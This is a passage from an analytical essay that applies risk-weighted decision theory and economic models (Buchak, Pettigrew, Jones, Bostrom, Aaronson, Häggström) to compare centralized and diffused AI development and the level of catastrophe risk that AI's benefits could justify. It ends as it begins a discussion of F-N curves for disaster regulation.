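and the stable job is clearly better. With r(p) = √p, the start-up is worth 4.88.

The rule also fits the Allais choices. If $1 million is worth 1, $5 million is worth 2, and r(p) = p², then in the first choice the guaranteed million is worth 1 and the risky alternative is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901. In the second choice, the safer option is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and the riskier one is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. A person can therefore prefer the safe option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second while valuing each outcome the same in both.

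The risk function does not change what a person believes. If Omar squares his probabilities, he still thinks catastrophe has a 5% chance under diffusion, and he should bet on it at the same odds as Ruth if the stakes are small enough to have no other effect on his choices. Buchak's rule therefore lets someone be openly cautious without inflating a forecast.

### Risk attitude in the shared forecast

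On the baseline values, the shared forecast includes three outcomes better than catastrophe. The table gives the chance, under each package, of doing at least as well as each of them.

| Improvement | Points gained | Chance under centralization | Chance under diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| From catastrophe to tyranny | 60 | 99% | 95% |
| From tyranny to the ordinary future | 30 | 90% | 94% |
| From the ordinary future to the exceptional one | 10 | 0% | 50% |

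With r(p) = p, this gives the same totals as before, 90.2 for diffusion and 86.4 for centralization. Squaring the probabilities gives

Centralization: 0.99² × 60 + 0.90² × 30 + 0² × 10 = 83.1

Diffusion: 0.95² × 60 + 0.94² × 30 + 0.50² × 10 = 83.2

The packages nearly tie. Cubing the probabilities puts centralization ahead, 80.1 to 77.6. So Omar can accept the forecast and Ruth's outcome values and still want centralization.

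He does have to be fairly cautious. The two packages tie when the exponent is about 2.02. With that exponent, Sheila would trade an even chance of 100 new species for a guarantee of about 25. With an exponent of 3, she would accept a guarantee of 13.

The reversal happens because a cautious person discounts uncertain hopes as well as giving extra weight to disasters. Moving from r(p) = p to r(p) = p³ lowers diffusion's value relative to centralization's by about 6.3 points. Diffusion loses about 4.4 points because catastrophe is more likely under it. It loses another 3.75 because a 50% chance of the 10 extra points from an exceptional future is worth 5 to Ruth but only 1.25 to Omar, who cubes the probabilities. It regains about 1.8 points because it offers the better chance of at least the ordinary future. If Omar gave the hope of an exceptional future its full weight, diffusion would still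 win by about 1.3 points.

Risk attitude also affects how much risk a person with given baseline values would accept. Ruth, who values the ordinary future at 90, would accept up to a 10% chance of catastrophe to get the exceptional one. A person with r(p) = p² and the same values would accept only about 5%, because 0.95² is about 0.90.

The results change completely for a person who ranks tyranny below catastrophe. The table repeats the calculation with the values from the previous section, 0 for tyranny and 60 for catastrophe.

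| Risk function | Baseline: centralization | Baseline: diffusion | Tyranny worst: centralization | Tyranny worst: diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 86.4 | 90.2 | 81.6 | 92.6 |
| p² | 83.1 | 83.2 | 74.0 | 87.8 |
| p³ | 80.1 | 77.6 | 67.1 | 84.4 |

For this person, caution strengthens the case for diffusion, increasing its lead from 11 points to more than 17. No risk function could reverse the result, because diffusion offers a better chance of avoiding tyranny (99% against 91%), of getting at least the ordinary future (94% against 90%) and of getting the exceptional one (50% against none). A risk function can make these chances count for more or less, but it cannot change which package has the larger one. The same holds for someone who thinks that catastrophe and tyranny are equally bad.

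On the baseline values, centralization has the better chance at only one step, avoiding catastrophe. A cautious person who considers catastrophe the worst outcome can prefer centralization for that reason alone. Risk aversion therefore favors whichever policy reduces the chance of the outcome a person fears most. A call for caution about AI does not by itself support centralization, because the person making it might be most afraid of whoever would be in charge.

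### Could caution favor human extinction?

Pettigrew applies Buchak's rule to humanity's long-term future and gets a disturbing result. He considers a donor who could support a charity that makes extinction slightly less likely or one that makes it slightly more likely. He models four possible futures and measures value in years of extraordinarily happy human life.

| Future | Value | Probability without a donation |
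|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Either charity would change the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other three probabilities would rise or fall in proportion. A donor who maximizes expected utility should help prevent extinction, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. That donation would be worth about a billion years of very happy life.

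Now suppose that only the donor's risk attitude changes, to the risk function r(p) = p^1.5. This is milder than squaring, and Sheila would trade an even chance of 100 species for a guarantee of about 35. The happy future's weight drops from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the miserable future's weight rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 6.7 million. Misery now counts nearly five times as much as happiness, so humanity's survival looks like a bad gamble, and the donor should pay to make extinction more likely.

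The result holds whatever the initial probability of extinction, but it depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. Pettigrew considers the possibility that art, science and other achievements make a happy future better than its pleasures alone would. With an exponent of 1.5, the donor should go back to preventing extinction if these achievements make the future more than 2.5 times as good. With an exponent of 1.6, the donor should not go back even if they make it eight times as good.

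Pettigrew does not urge anyone to hasten extinction. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the values or the ethical theory he started from, but he stays neutral. One could also blame the decision rule, although it works here as it did in the shared forecast. The worst outcome on Pettigrew's list, worse than extinction, is a billion years of suffering, perhaps with most people enslaved to a small oligarchy, and a cautious donor will give up a great deal to make that less likely. He also argues that even people who are not cautious should act cautiously when their choices affect others, which raises the separate question of whose risk attitude should count.

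In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) reply that the conclusion does not follow even for a very cautious donor. Such a donor could work directly against the causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism. If two projects reduce the chance of misery equally, but one makes good futures more likely and the other makes extinction more likely, the first is better whatever the donor's attitude to risk.

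Their second objection is practical, that a donor who tried to escape the miserable future by hastening extinction could make that future more likely. Almost nobody would agree to a peaceful end to humanity, so the realistic ways to hasten extinction are violent or reckless, such as building weapons for a great-power war or rushing the development of advanced AI. Each could leave people alive in a much worse world. For example, AI might take power from humanity without killing everyone.

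Both replies accept the risk-averse rule but dispute the options or their effects. The first also applies to AI policy, where a person who dreads tyranny might do better to look for a form of centralization with strong limits on the people in charge than to accept diffusion's higher chance of catastrophe. Neither of Ruth and Omar's two packages includes such a compromise, so they cannot use their forecast to estimate how much it would help.

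Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also found a case in which the rule has an odd result. Suppose there is a 30% chance that all civilizations become dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70% chance that all become utopias, worth 100 each. Humanity lives on one planet, and another civilization will arise on a second. With r(p) = p², this gamble is not worth taking on either planet. If humanity ends itself now, the second planet still faces the gamble, which has a value of −2. If humanity waits, it has a 50% chance of reaching the second planet and ending the gamble there too. Waiting cuts the chance of a dystopia from 30% to 15%, but its value is −15.5, because it also cuts the chance of a utopia from 70% to 35%, and the rule gives that smaller chance very little weight. So a person who follows the rule can prefer an act that makes the worst outcome more likely. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether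 this is a good reason to abandon the rule.

### Shared outcomes and changes of plan

The case against breaking the independence axiom looks stronger when a choice unfolds over time. Suppose Omar has the risk function r(p) = p³ and a coin toss will decide whether policy matters. If it lands heads, researchers make AI so safe that the exceptional future arrives under either package. If it lands tails, the shared forecast applies.

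The coin cuts diffusion's lead in Ruth's totals from 3.8 points to 1.9, but she favors diffusion with or without it. Omar's choice depends on the coin. Before the toss, his totals are 87.2 for diffusion and 86.1 for centralization, so he should plan on diffusion. If the coin lands tails, he is back to the original forecast, and centralization wins by 80.1 to 77.6. He has changed his mind after an event that he knew might happen and that gave him no new information about either policy.

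The reversal comes from the weight given to the best outcome. Before the coin lands, diffusion has a 75% chance of leading to the exceptional future, which gets a weight of 0.75³, or about 42%. After tails, the chance falls to 50% and the weight to 0.50³, or 12.5%.

Briggs argues that people with such preferences will sometimes follow a plan that is worse, by their own standards, than another available to them. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak answers by distinguishing three ways to choose over time. A naive chooser does whatever looks best at each moment, and Buchak agrees that this can be irrational. A sophisticated chooser predicts what they will want later and plans around it. A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it. A resolute Omar would choose diffusion after tails even though he would by then prefer centralization. A sophisticated Omar would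 foresee his change of mind and give up as much as 1.1 points to stop himself from acting on it.

Briggs's objection applies to the sophisticated chooser, who accepts a loss to get something the resolute chooser gets without one. Buchak replies that the option without the loss was never available to someone whose later self will decide afresh. The earlier and later selves are like two players in a game who each act rationally and end up with a result that is worse for both. If a person is a single agent who can commit to a plan, resolute choice avoids the loss. She concedes that her theory fails for anyone who both accepts sophisticated choice and thinks such losses are irrational.

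Resolute choice is harder for a government than for a person, because later officials may never have agreed to the plan. A government could bind its successors to diffusion by having developers publish their models' weights before the coin landed, since nobody could recall them afterward. It has no equally permanent way to commit to centralization.

A related objection is that a risk-averse person will turn down a guaranteed profit. Buchak discusses an example from the philosopher James Joyce, in which Jacob squares his probabilities and values each dollar equally. One bookmaker offers to sell him, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if an event with a 30% chance occurs. A second offers to buy the same ticket from him for 50 cents. On its own, the ticket is worth only 0.3² × $1 = 9 cents to Jacob, so he refuses the first offer. He would want at least 51 cents to risk paying out $1, so he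 also refuses the second and misses a certain profit of 40 cents. Buchak replies that Jacob should accept both offers if he knows both are coming, because together they carry no risk, but that he makes no mistake by refusing the first if he doesn't know about the second.

Her answer requires people to evaluate their choices together. A cautious person should therefore judge each license, export control or model release alongside other AI policies. Two policies that look too risky separately might be safe together if each succeeds when the other fails.

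### How finely must a forecast divide the outcomes?

Expected utility has a practical advantage. If the ordinary good future could turn out somewhat better or worse than 90, Ruth can use the average and get the right answer. Buchak agrees that someone following her rule cannot do this, because the rule applies to final outcomes, and an average doesn't show how widely those outcomes are spread.

The difference can decide the policy. Suppose the ordinary future has an even chance of being worth 80 or 100. Its average is still 90, so the expected utilities of the packages are still 86.4 and 90.2. But with r(p) = p³, diffusion now beats centralization 75.5 to 74.6, whereas before it lost 77.6 to 80.1. Centralization had appealed to Omar partly because of its 90% chance of at least 90 points, which it no longer offers.

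Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg have used this feature against Buchak's account of the Allais choices. They point out that a million dollars is itself a gamble, since it might buy a happy life or a house that turns out badly. When they gave each prize a realistic spread of values, the rule often failed to produce the preferences it was meant to explain. Buchak answered that large sums mainly protect people from very bad lives, and that a spread with this shape fits better. She also argued that people in a thought experiment treat a million dollars as a good of fixed value. Thoma and Weisberg reject both answers in *No escape from Allais* (2019).

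Even if Buchak is right about Allais, no forecast of AI's effects comes close to listing final outcomes. The category "lasting tyranny", for example, covers everything from mild rule by a few to a police state. Anyone who reports a risk-weighted total for such a forecast should check whether splitting the broad categories changes which option ranks first.

Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, object to a different feature of the rule. They think a person who is indifferent between two options should also be indifferent to letting a coin toss choose between them. With r(p) = p², the packages are worth 83.1 and 83.2, but a coin toss between them is worth only 82.5, so Omar would object to settling a near tie by chance. They propose another risk-averse theory that avoids this result and lets people become more cautious as the stakes rise, so a person can reject Buchak's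 formula without accepting expected utility.

### Does caution disappear in the long run?

Thoma's main objection starts with a story from the economist Paul Samuelson, who offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would gladly accept a hundred such bets, since he would then be almost certain to come out ahead. Buchak's rule can explain both answers. If the colleague values each dollar equally and has the risk function r(p) = p², a single bet is worth −100 + 0.5² × 300 = −$25. Three bets together are already worth taking, and a hundred are worth more than $4,000.

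Thoma points out that people face a long series of risky choices over their lives. If they plan resolutely, they should see each small bet as part of that series and accept it whenever its expected value is positive. A risk-averse person who thinks ahead would then act almost exactly like someone who maximizes expected utility, so Buchak's theory would no longer justify the everyday caution that made it appealing.

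Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, proves a version of this claim but argues that it does not defeat risk aversion. If enough further gambles follow, a person with a continuous risk function will prefer the option with the higher expected value. The number required depends on how cautious the person is and how much is at stake, and it may be more than anyone faces in a lifetime. For any fixed number of later gambles, some choice has stakes high enough for even a moderately cautious person to prefer the safer option. Such high-stakes choices are the ones a moral theory most needs to get right, and Wilkinson's examples include Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons and a leader's decision to start a war.

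Choosing between centralization and diffusion is more like Truman's decision than Samuelson's bets. Governments will make many smaller choices about AI, and for those the long-run argument is a reason not to be timid about a chatbot's errors or a single failed product. But repeated gambles reassure a cautious person only because later wins can make up for earlier losses, and a catastrophe that ended civilization would leave no later gambles to make up for it.

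## How much risk of catastrophe could the benefits of AI justify?

Omar could also part ways with Ruth over the good that a restriction would prevent. Ruth gives the exceptional future 100 points and the ordinary good future 90. Suppose Omar thinks that faster growth and medical progress would leave people no better off in the end, and gives both futures 90. If he shares her other values and maximizes expected utility as she does, his totals are

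Centralization: 0.01 × 0 + 0.09 × 60 + 0.90 × 90 + 0 × 90 = 86.4

Diffusion: 0.05 × 0 + 0.01 × 60 + 0.44 × 90 + 0.50 × 90 = 85.2

Centralization now wins by 1.2 points, although the probabilities are the same. This lead comes from catastrophe and tyranny alone. A 50% chance of the exceptional future makes up the difference only if that future is at least 2.4 points better than the ordinary one. Omar should therefore switch to diffusion only if he values the exceptional future above 92.4, so he can favor centralization even if he gives the extra benefits some value.

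Most people would struggle to say whether such a future is 2 points better or 10. It may be easier to ask how large a risk of catastrophe they would take to get it. If catastrophe has a value of 0, a risk δ is worth taking when (1 − δ) × U(with the benefit) is greater than U(without it). The highest acceptable risk, or cutoff, is therefore

δ* = 1 − U(without) / U(with)

Ruth's cutoff for exchanging the ordinary future for the exceptional one is 1 − 90/100, or 10%. Someone who values the exceptional future at 92.4 has a cutoff of 1 − 90/92.4, or 2.6%. So anyone who accepts the shared forecast and, like Ruth, values tyranny at two-thirds of the ordinary future should choose diffusion if their cutoff is above 2.6% and centralization if it is below. Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate such cutoffs from what people already value, and their answers range from under 2% to 97%.

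### The price of a year of life

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones starts from what Americans pay for safety. He values the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. The average person consumes about $40,000 worth of goods and services a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. *American Economic Review: Insights* published a version of the paper in 2024.

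Jones first imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year it runs, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A 1% chance of losing something worth six years of consumption costs 6% of consumption. The gain is 10%, so people should run the AI. If the annual risk is 2%, the cost is 12%, and they should switch it off at once. Writing g for the growth rate, δ for the annual risk and v(c) for the value of a year of life at consumption level c, the AI is worth running as long as

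δ × v(c) < g

With a 1% risk, people should stop when v(c) has risen from 6 to 10. It rises because richer people get less from an extra dollar and so would give up more dollars to stay alive. How fast it rises depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Doubling people's consumption cuts the value of their next dollar to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

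The advice depends heavily on γ. If the annual risk of extinction is 1%, people with γ at 1 should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%. Jones made up the annual risks he uses, 1% and 2%, and stresses how sensitive the result is to them. At 2%, people with γ at 1 should not run the AI at all.

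### From growth to a cutoff

Jones's second model uses a one-time risk instead of an annual one. People decide once whether to adopt AI, and if they do, everyone dies immediately with probability δ. If they survive, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. The cutoff is δ* in the equation above, where U is the total value of all future years.

The case of γ = 2 is easy to work through. Set today's consumption at 1 and the value of being dead at 0. The value of a year of life is then

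u(c) = 7 − 1/c

which gives 6 today, as it should. Jones discounts later years by 2% a year, half of it because people die and half because of impatience, after an adjustment for births. A constant 7 a year is worth 7/0.02 = 350 in total. With ordinary growth people approach 7 slowly and fall short of that total by 25, which leaves 325. With AI they approach it faster and fall short by only 8.3, which leaves 341.7. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

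Infinite consumption would remove the shortfall and bring the total to 350, but this raises the cutoff only to 7.1%. No amount of wealth can make a year worth more than 7, and economists call a utility function with such a ceiling bounded. A year today is already worth 6, and ordinary growth would close most of the gap anyway. The table gives Jones's cutoffs for three values of γ, including one just above 1.

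| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, and any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes γ is above 1. Raising γ from 1 to 2 lowers the highest acceptable risk for 10% growth from about 35% to about 5%, but the choice between those values rests partly on extrapolation, because nobody has observed how people value consumption at 50 times today's level.

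The last two columns show the results if AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. For γ = 3, this raises the cutoff from 1.9% to 26.5%. The lower death rate cuts the discount rate from 2% a year to 1.5%, which makes the total value of a life a third larger even if each year is worth the same. That gain alone would justify a risk of 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. The ceiling on the value of consumption does not limit this gain, because each extra year is worth as much as the last, apart from the discount. For anyone with a γ of 2 or more, doubling the length of life justifies a far larger risk than unlimited wealth does.

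Ruth and Omar should therefore say what they mean by an exceptional future. If she pictures 200-year lives and he pictures larger houses, they are valuing different outcomes, and the forecast should list each in its own row.

In Jones's model, γ describes how outcomes are valued, although economists call it the coefficient of relative risk aversion. His decision-maker maximizes expected utility and has no further aversion to risk. Someone who also squared probabilities, as Buchak's rule permits, would have a lower cutoff, about 2.5% instead of 4.9% for 10% growth and γ = 2.

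Jones lists safety investment and delay among the things he leaves out. Houlden (2024) added both in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, an extension of Jones's paper, and in August 2025 corrected an error in the results on pausing. With the corrected code, a pause is sometimes the best choice. Other economists have modeled the same trade-off, including Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which compares scenarios of extinction risk and growth. Pethokoukis, in *The economics of AI apocalypse*, took their paper as a sign that some people worried about AI want to end its development altogether.

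### A cutoff of 97%

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gets a much higher figure by counting years of life instead of consumption. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give people about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a risk x of killing everyone raises life expectancy when

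(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x can be as high as 97%.

The result depends on the assumption of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The result also depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the 40 years are worth about 18 and the 1,400 are worth about 33. The table shows how the cutoff changes as Bostrom adds discounting and two further assumptions to the model.

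| Assumptions | Cutoff for launching now rather than never |
|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | 72% |
| The same, and extra years lose value with a curvature of 0.26 | 61% |

These figures follow from Bostrom's formulas and are consistent with the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which cover seven fixed levels of risk. Under the last set of assumptions, if safety never improves, launching is better than never launching when the risk is 50% and worse when it is 80%.

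A 50% risk is below the 61% cutoff, but that does not make it acceptable when a lower risk is available. Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk while people wait. But waiting also means that more people die before the launch, about one in 40 each year. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. On the last set of assumptions, if the risk is 50% today, people should wait 8.4 years and launch when it has fallen to about 21%. If it starts at 20%, they should wait about a year, and if it starts at 5%, they should launch immediately.

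Bostrom also models a burst of safety progress once the system is finished, because he expects researchers to learn fastest when they can study it. In many versions of this model, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely.

Bostrom's calculations cover only the interests of people alive today, which he says is not the moral view he would endorse overall. He also acknowledges that they assume someone can choose the launch date, whereas a real pause could go wrong in many ways. He concludes that his analysis supports no particular policy on its own.

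In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader pointed out that AI might do worse than kill everyone, because the powerful might align it to themselves and dominate everyone else forever. The simple model omits this possibility but can include it. If there is a 10% chance of 1,400 years of servitude, and each such year is as bad as an ordinary year is good, the highest acceptable risk of extinction falls from 97% to 77%. At a 49% chance of servitude, no extra risk of extinction is acceptable.

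In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that people want more than long and pleasant lives, and that Bostrom ignores whether they would consent to the risk. He guesses that most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for a thousand-year life. He offers no survey, but his guess points to a real weakness in counting only life years, which leaves out that someone might refuse because they care about humanity's survival for its own sake.

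### Why Bostrom's 0.26 is not Jones's 2

Jones and Bostrom both use the symbol γ and the same family of utility functions, but their γs measure the curvature of different things. Bostrom's value of 0.26 therefore doesn't necessarily imply a much higher tolerance for risk than Jones's 2 or 3.

Jones's γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value within a year, while Bostrom's measures how quickly extra quality-adjusted life years lose value over a whole life. A quality-adjusted life year is a unit from health economics in which a year in full health counts as one and a year in poor health counts as less. Bostrom discounts these years, adds them up to a total x, and values the life in proportion to x^0.74, so doubling the total makes a life about 67% better. Jones also discounts the years and adds them up, but he applies no further curvature, so his γ would be 0 on Bostrom's scale.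 Jones's cautious consumer is in this respect more willing than Bostrom's to gamble with the length of life, which is why a lower death rate raises Jones's cutoffs so much.

Jones's γ of 2 gives absurd results in Bostrom's formula. A life of x years would have a value of −1/x, which falls without limit as x approaches zero. Immediate death would then be infinitely bad, and no risk of it would be acceptable.

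The two models also differ on how good a year can be. In some versions of his model, Bostrom assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good. In Jones's model with γ = 2, the best possible year is worth 7 and today's is worth 6, so no amount of consumption could make life twice as good. Anyone defending Bostrom's assumption would have to appeal to something other than consumption, such as better health or freedom from drudgery.

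Bostrom takes the curvature of 0.26 from health research, where estimates of the exponent (one minus the curvature) run from about 0.65 to 0.85. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. A person with a curvature of 0.26 would also refuse, but would accept if winning gave them a little more than two and a half times as many discounted years. Anyone who finds that reckless can use a higher curvature, which gives a lower cutoff.

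### The Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was working on AI safety at OpenAI when he wrote *Should GPT exist?* (2023). In it, he defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in order for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He writes that his own might be as high as 2%.

Some readers mistook Aaronson's 2% risk tolerance for his estimate of the danger. He corrected them in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* and separately estimated a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favored going ahead with extreme caution. He could revise either his tolerance or his estimate without changing the other. If new evidence raised his estimate to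 10%, his tolerance could stay at 2%, and he would have a reason to oppose going ahead.

The benefit in Aaronson's definition is knowledge. For example, he suggests a future AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. People have no reason to take further risks for answers they already have, so a Faust parameter should shrink as people answer open questions. Someone who also hopes for cures or longer lives might reasonably accept a risk above 2%.

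In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) warns against applying the 2% figure to each new model. If 2% is acceptable for one release, he points out, it would presumably be acceptable for the next one and for every competitor's, and after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If the releases are independent, the formula for separate actors applies, and the chance of surviving 35 releases at 2% each is 0.98^35, or 49%. To keep the total risk of 35 releases at 2%, each one could carry no more than about 0.06%, or one chance in 1,700.

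As with separate actors, a shared cause changes the total risk. If there is a 2% chance that present methods ever lead to a fatal system, then 35 releases carry a total risk of 2%. Surviving the early releases would then be some evidence that the methods are safe, though weaker evidence if each model is much more capable than the one before. The truth probably lies between this case and one in which each release's risk is independent.

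Häggström's objection doesn't apply to Aaronson's original definition, because Aaronson was weighing AI's total risk against its total benefit. It does apply to anyone who turns such a number into a limit for each product. An annual or per-release risk should be used as it is in Jones's first model, by comparing the danger of the next step with its benefit and stopping when the benefit no longer justifies the danger.

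The pace of releases also differs between the two packages. Ten developers that each release two models a year would reach 35 releases in less than two years, while a single state project with one release a year would take 35 years. The same limit on risk per release would therefore permit very different risks per decade, unless regulators tightened it as the number of developers grew.

### What changes if future generations count?

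Bostrom reaches 97% by counting only the 40 or so remaining years of life that extinction would take from each living person. Extinction would also prevent future people from being born. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10^16 people could yet live on Earth. At 70 years each, they would live 7 × 10^17 years in total. Giving each of today's eight billion people another 1,360 years would add about 10^13 years. If those future people gained nothing from AI, counting their lives would lower the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about one in 64,000.

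Later people would probably gain from it, however. If AI made every future life as long as Bostrom imagines, the cutoff would go back up to 97%. But that cutoff still compares launching now with never launching, and distant generations could benefit from a later launch too. If civilization could last a million years, a ten-year delay would use up 0.001% of its future, so the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of permanent ruin by more than one in 100,000. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be right from this point of view. People who count only those now alive have much less reason to wait, since many of those now alive would die during the delay.

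Jones finds a similar split. When he reduces the discount rate so that later generations count for more, the cutoff for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with γ at 3. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises to about 91% for both values of γ. In the model, the birth rate stays the same while deaths fall, so the population grows faster forever. With little discounting, the additional people eventually account for most of total welfare.

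Jones offers a simpler case to show that the result does not depend on endless population growth. If the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long, the world holds twice as many people at any time, and a utilitarian who counts everyone equally would accept up to a 50% risk. This still assumes the planet has room for them. If longer lives meant proportionately fewer births, the total number of years lived would not change, and such a utilitarian would accept no risk for longevity alone. Someone who cares about how long each individual lives might still accept a large risk.

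Häggström is wary of multiplying very small probabilities by very large numbers of lives. He gives the results serious weight but does not treat them as decisive. He also thinks the argument about distant generations is unnecessary, because he puts the present risk at well over 10%, which is enough to worry people who care only about themselves and their families.

In the online debate about Bostrom's paper, a critic replied that ordinary people plainly care about future generations, citing climate policy and the storage of nuclear waste. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on their present citizens and often leave debts to later ones. Both could be right, since a person can care about humanity's survival and still give today's people much more weight. Even a small weight on future lives matters, though. If a future life counted for a thousandth of a present one, the one-in-64,000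 cutoff would rise only to about 1.5%.

### From building AI to sharing it

Jones and Bostrom ask whether or when to build advanced AI. Neither compares a world in which a few supervised actors hold it with one in which many do. Anyone applying their cutoffs to that choice would also have to estimate how each arrangement changes the chance of catastrophe, how likely the benefits are under each, and how likely and how bad a lasting tyranny would be.

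The probabilities come from the shared forecast and the values from the cutoffs. If catastrophe is worth 0 and the exceptional future 100, a cutoff of 4.9% makes the ordinary future worth 95.1. The table repeats this calculation for several cutoffs, with tyranny always worth two-thirds as much as the ordinary future.

| Source of the cutoff | Cutoff | Ordinary future | Centralization | Diffusion |
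|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, 10% growth, γ = 3 | 1.9% | 98.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Aaronson's Faust parameter | 2% | 98.0 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Jones, 10% growth, γ = 2 | 4.9% | 95.1 | 91.3 | 92.5 |
| Ruth's baseline values | 10% | 90.0 | 86.4 | 90.2 |
| Jones, 10% growth, γ = 3, death rate halved | 26.5% | 73.5 | 70.6 | 82.8 |
| Bostrom's simple model | 97.1% | 2.9 | 2.7 | 51.3 |

Someone who expects only faster growth, and for whom extra consumption quickly loses its value, should slightly prefer centralization, while someone who expects much longer lives should strongly prefer diffusion. Aaronson's row is only an illustration, because his 2% was the risk he would accept in exchange for knowledge, and he was not discussing these packages.

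The large margins at the bottom of the table come from the forecast's assumption that centralization rules out the exceptional future. But Bostrom argues for building superintelligence, which a state project might also do. If the exceptional future were as likely under centralization as under diffusion whenever things go well, centralization would score 91.2 on Ruth's values and diffusion 90.2. A person with very high hopes for AI would then have even more reason to choose the package with the lower risk of catastrophe, because they would lose more in a catastrophe. High hopes therefore favor diffusion only if sharing AI makes the benefits more likely. Ruth and Omar agree that it does, but many real opponents still disagree about this factual question.

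A selfish developer may also accept more risk than the public should. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that actors who value only their own survival should take larger risks. Spreading safety techniques might therefore backfire in some cases, because a developer who would not launch at a 99% risk of death might launch if the techniques lowered it to 90%. Diffusion lets more actors make that decision, though an unaccountable ruler under centralization could make it too.

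Several of the risks Bostrom lists for restricting AI are risks of tyranny. If a moratorium exempts national security, AI work may move to the military, where the public sees less of it and a coup becomes easier. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require an apparatus that later governments could abuse. These dangers belong in the forecast's 9% chance of tyranny under centralization, and a cutoff based only on extinction risk and benefits leaves them out.

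A government could combine the packages by centralizing AI for a few years while safety research continues, then letting it spread. This would delay the benefits without giving them up. Bostrom's preferred pause, just before wide release, would work this way. He thinks a pause is least dangerous when the leading developer chooses it voluntarily and gives up part of its lead, because that requires no new enforcement agency and ends when a rival catches up. But he puts today's leads at only a few months. Sharing AI widely would probably shorten them, and a developer can no longer pause a model once it has published the weights.

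## Does one large disaster count for more than many small ones?

The catastrophe in the shared forecast ends civilization, but AI could also cause disasters that kill a thousand people or a million. Centralization and diffusion might cause the same number of deaths on average but differ in how many people die at once. Suppose Ruth considers a thousand deaths equally bad whether they happen together or separately, while Omar is scale-averse, meaning he considers one event that kills many people worse than separate events that kill the same number in total. Scale aversion affects how Omar values outcomes, so he can still maximize expected utility.

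Safety regulators have long suspected that the public puts up with many small accidents more readily than with rare severe ones, even when the small ones do more harm overall. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, a research review by Rheinberger and Treich (2016), quotes a 1975 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission report that suggested this.

### How to read an F-N curve

Engineers use F-N curves to compare accidents of different sizes. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Suppose a chemical plant has, on average, an accident that kills 5 people once every 1,000 years, one that kills 60 once every 10,000 years and one that kills 500 once every million years. The last two kill at least 50 people, so F at N = 50 is 1/10,000 + 1/1,000,000, or about once in 9,900 years.

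Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the number by ten. A regulator can draw a limit across the chart and require a plant's whole curve to stay below it. The usual limit has the form

F(N) ≤ C / N^α

which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. C sets its height, and its slope is −α. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. With a slope of −2, it must be a hundred times as rare. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, calls the first limit risk neutral and the second risk averse.

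### The British and Dutch limits

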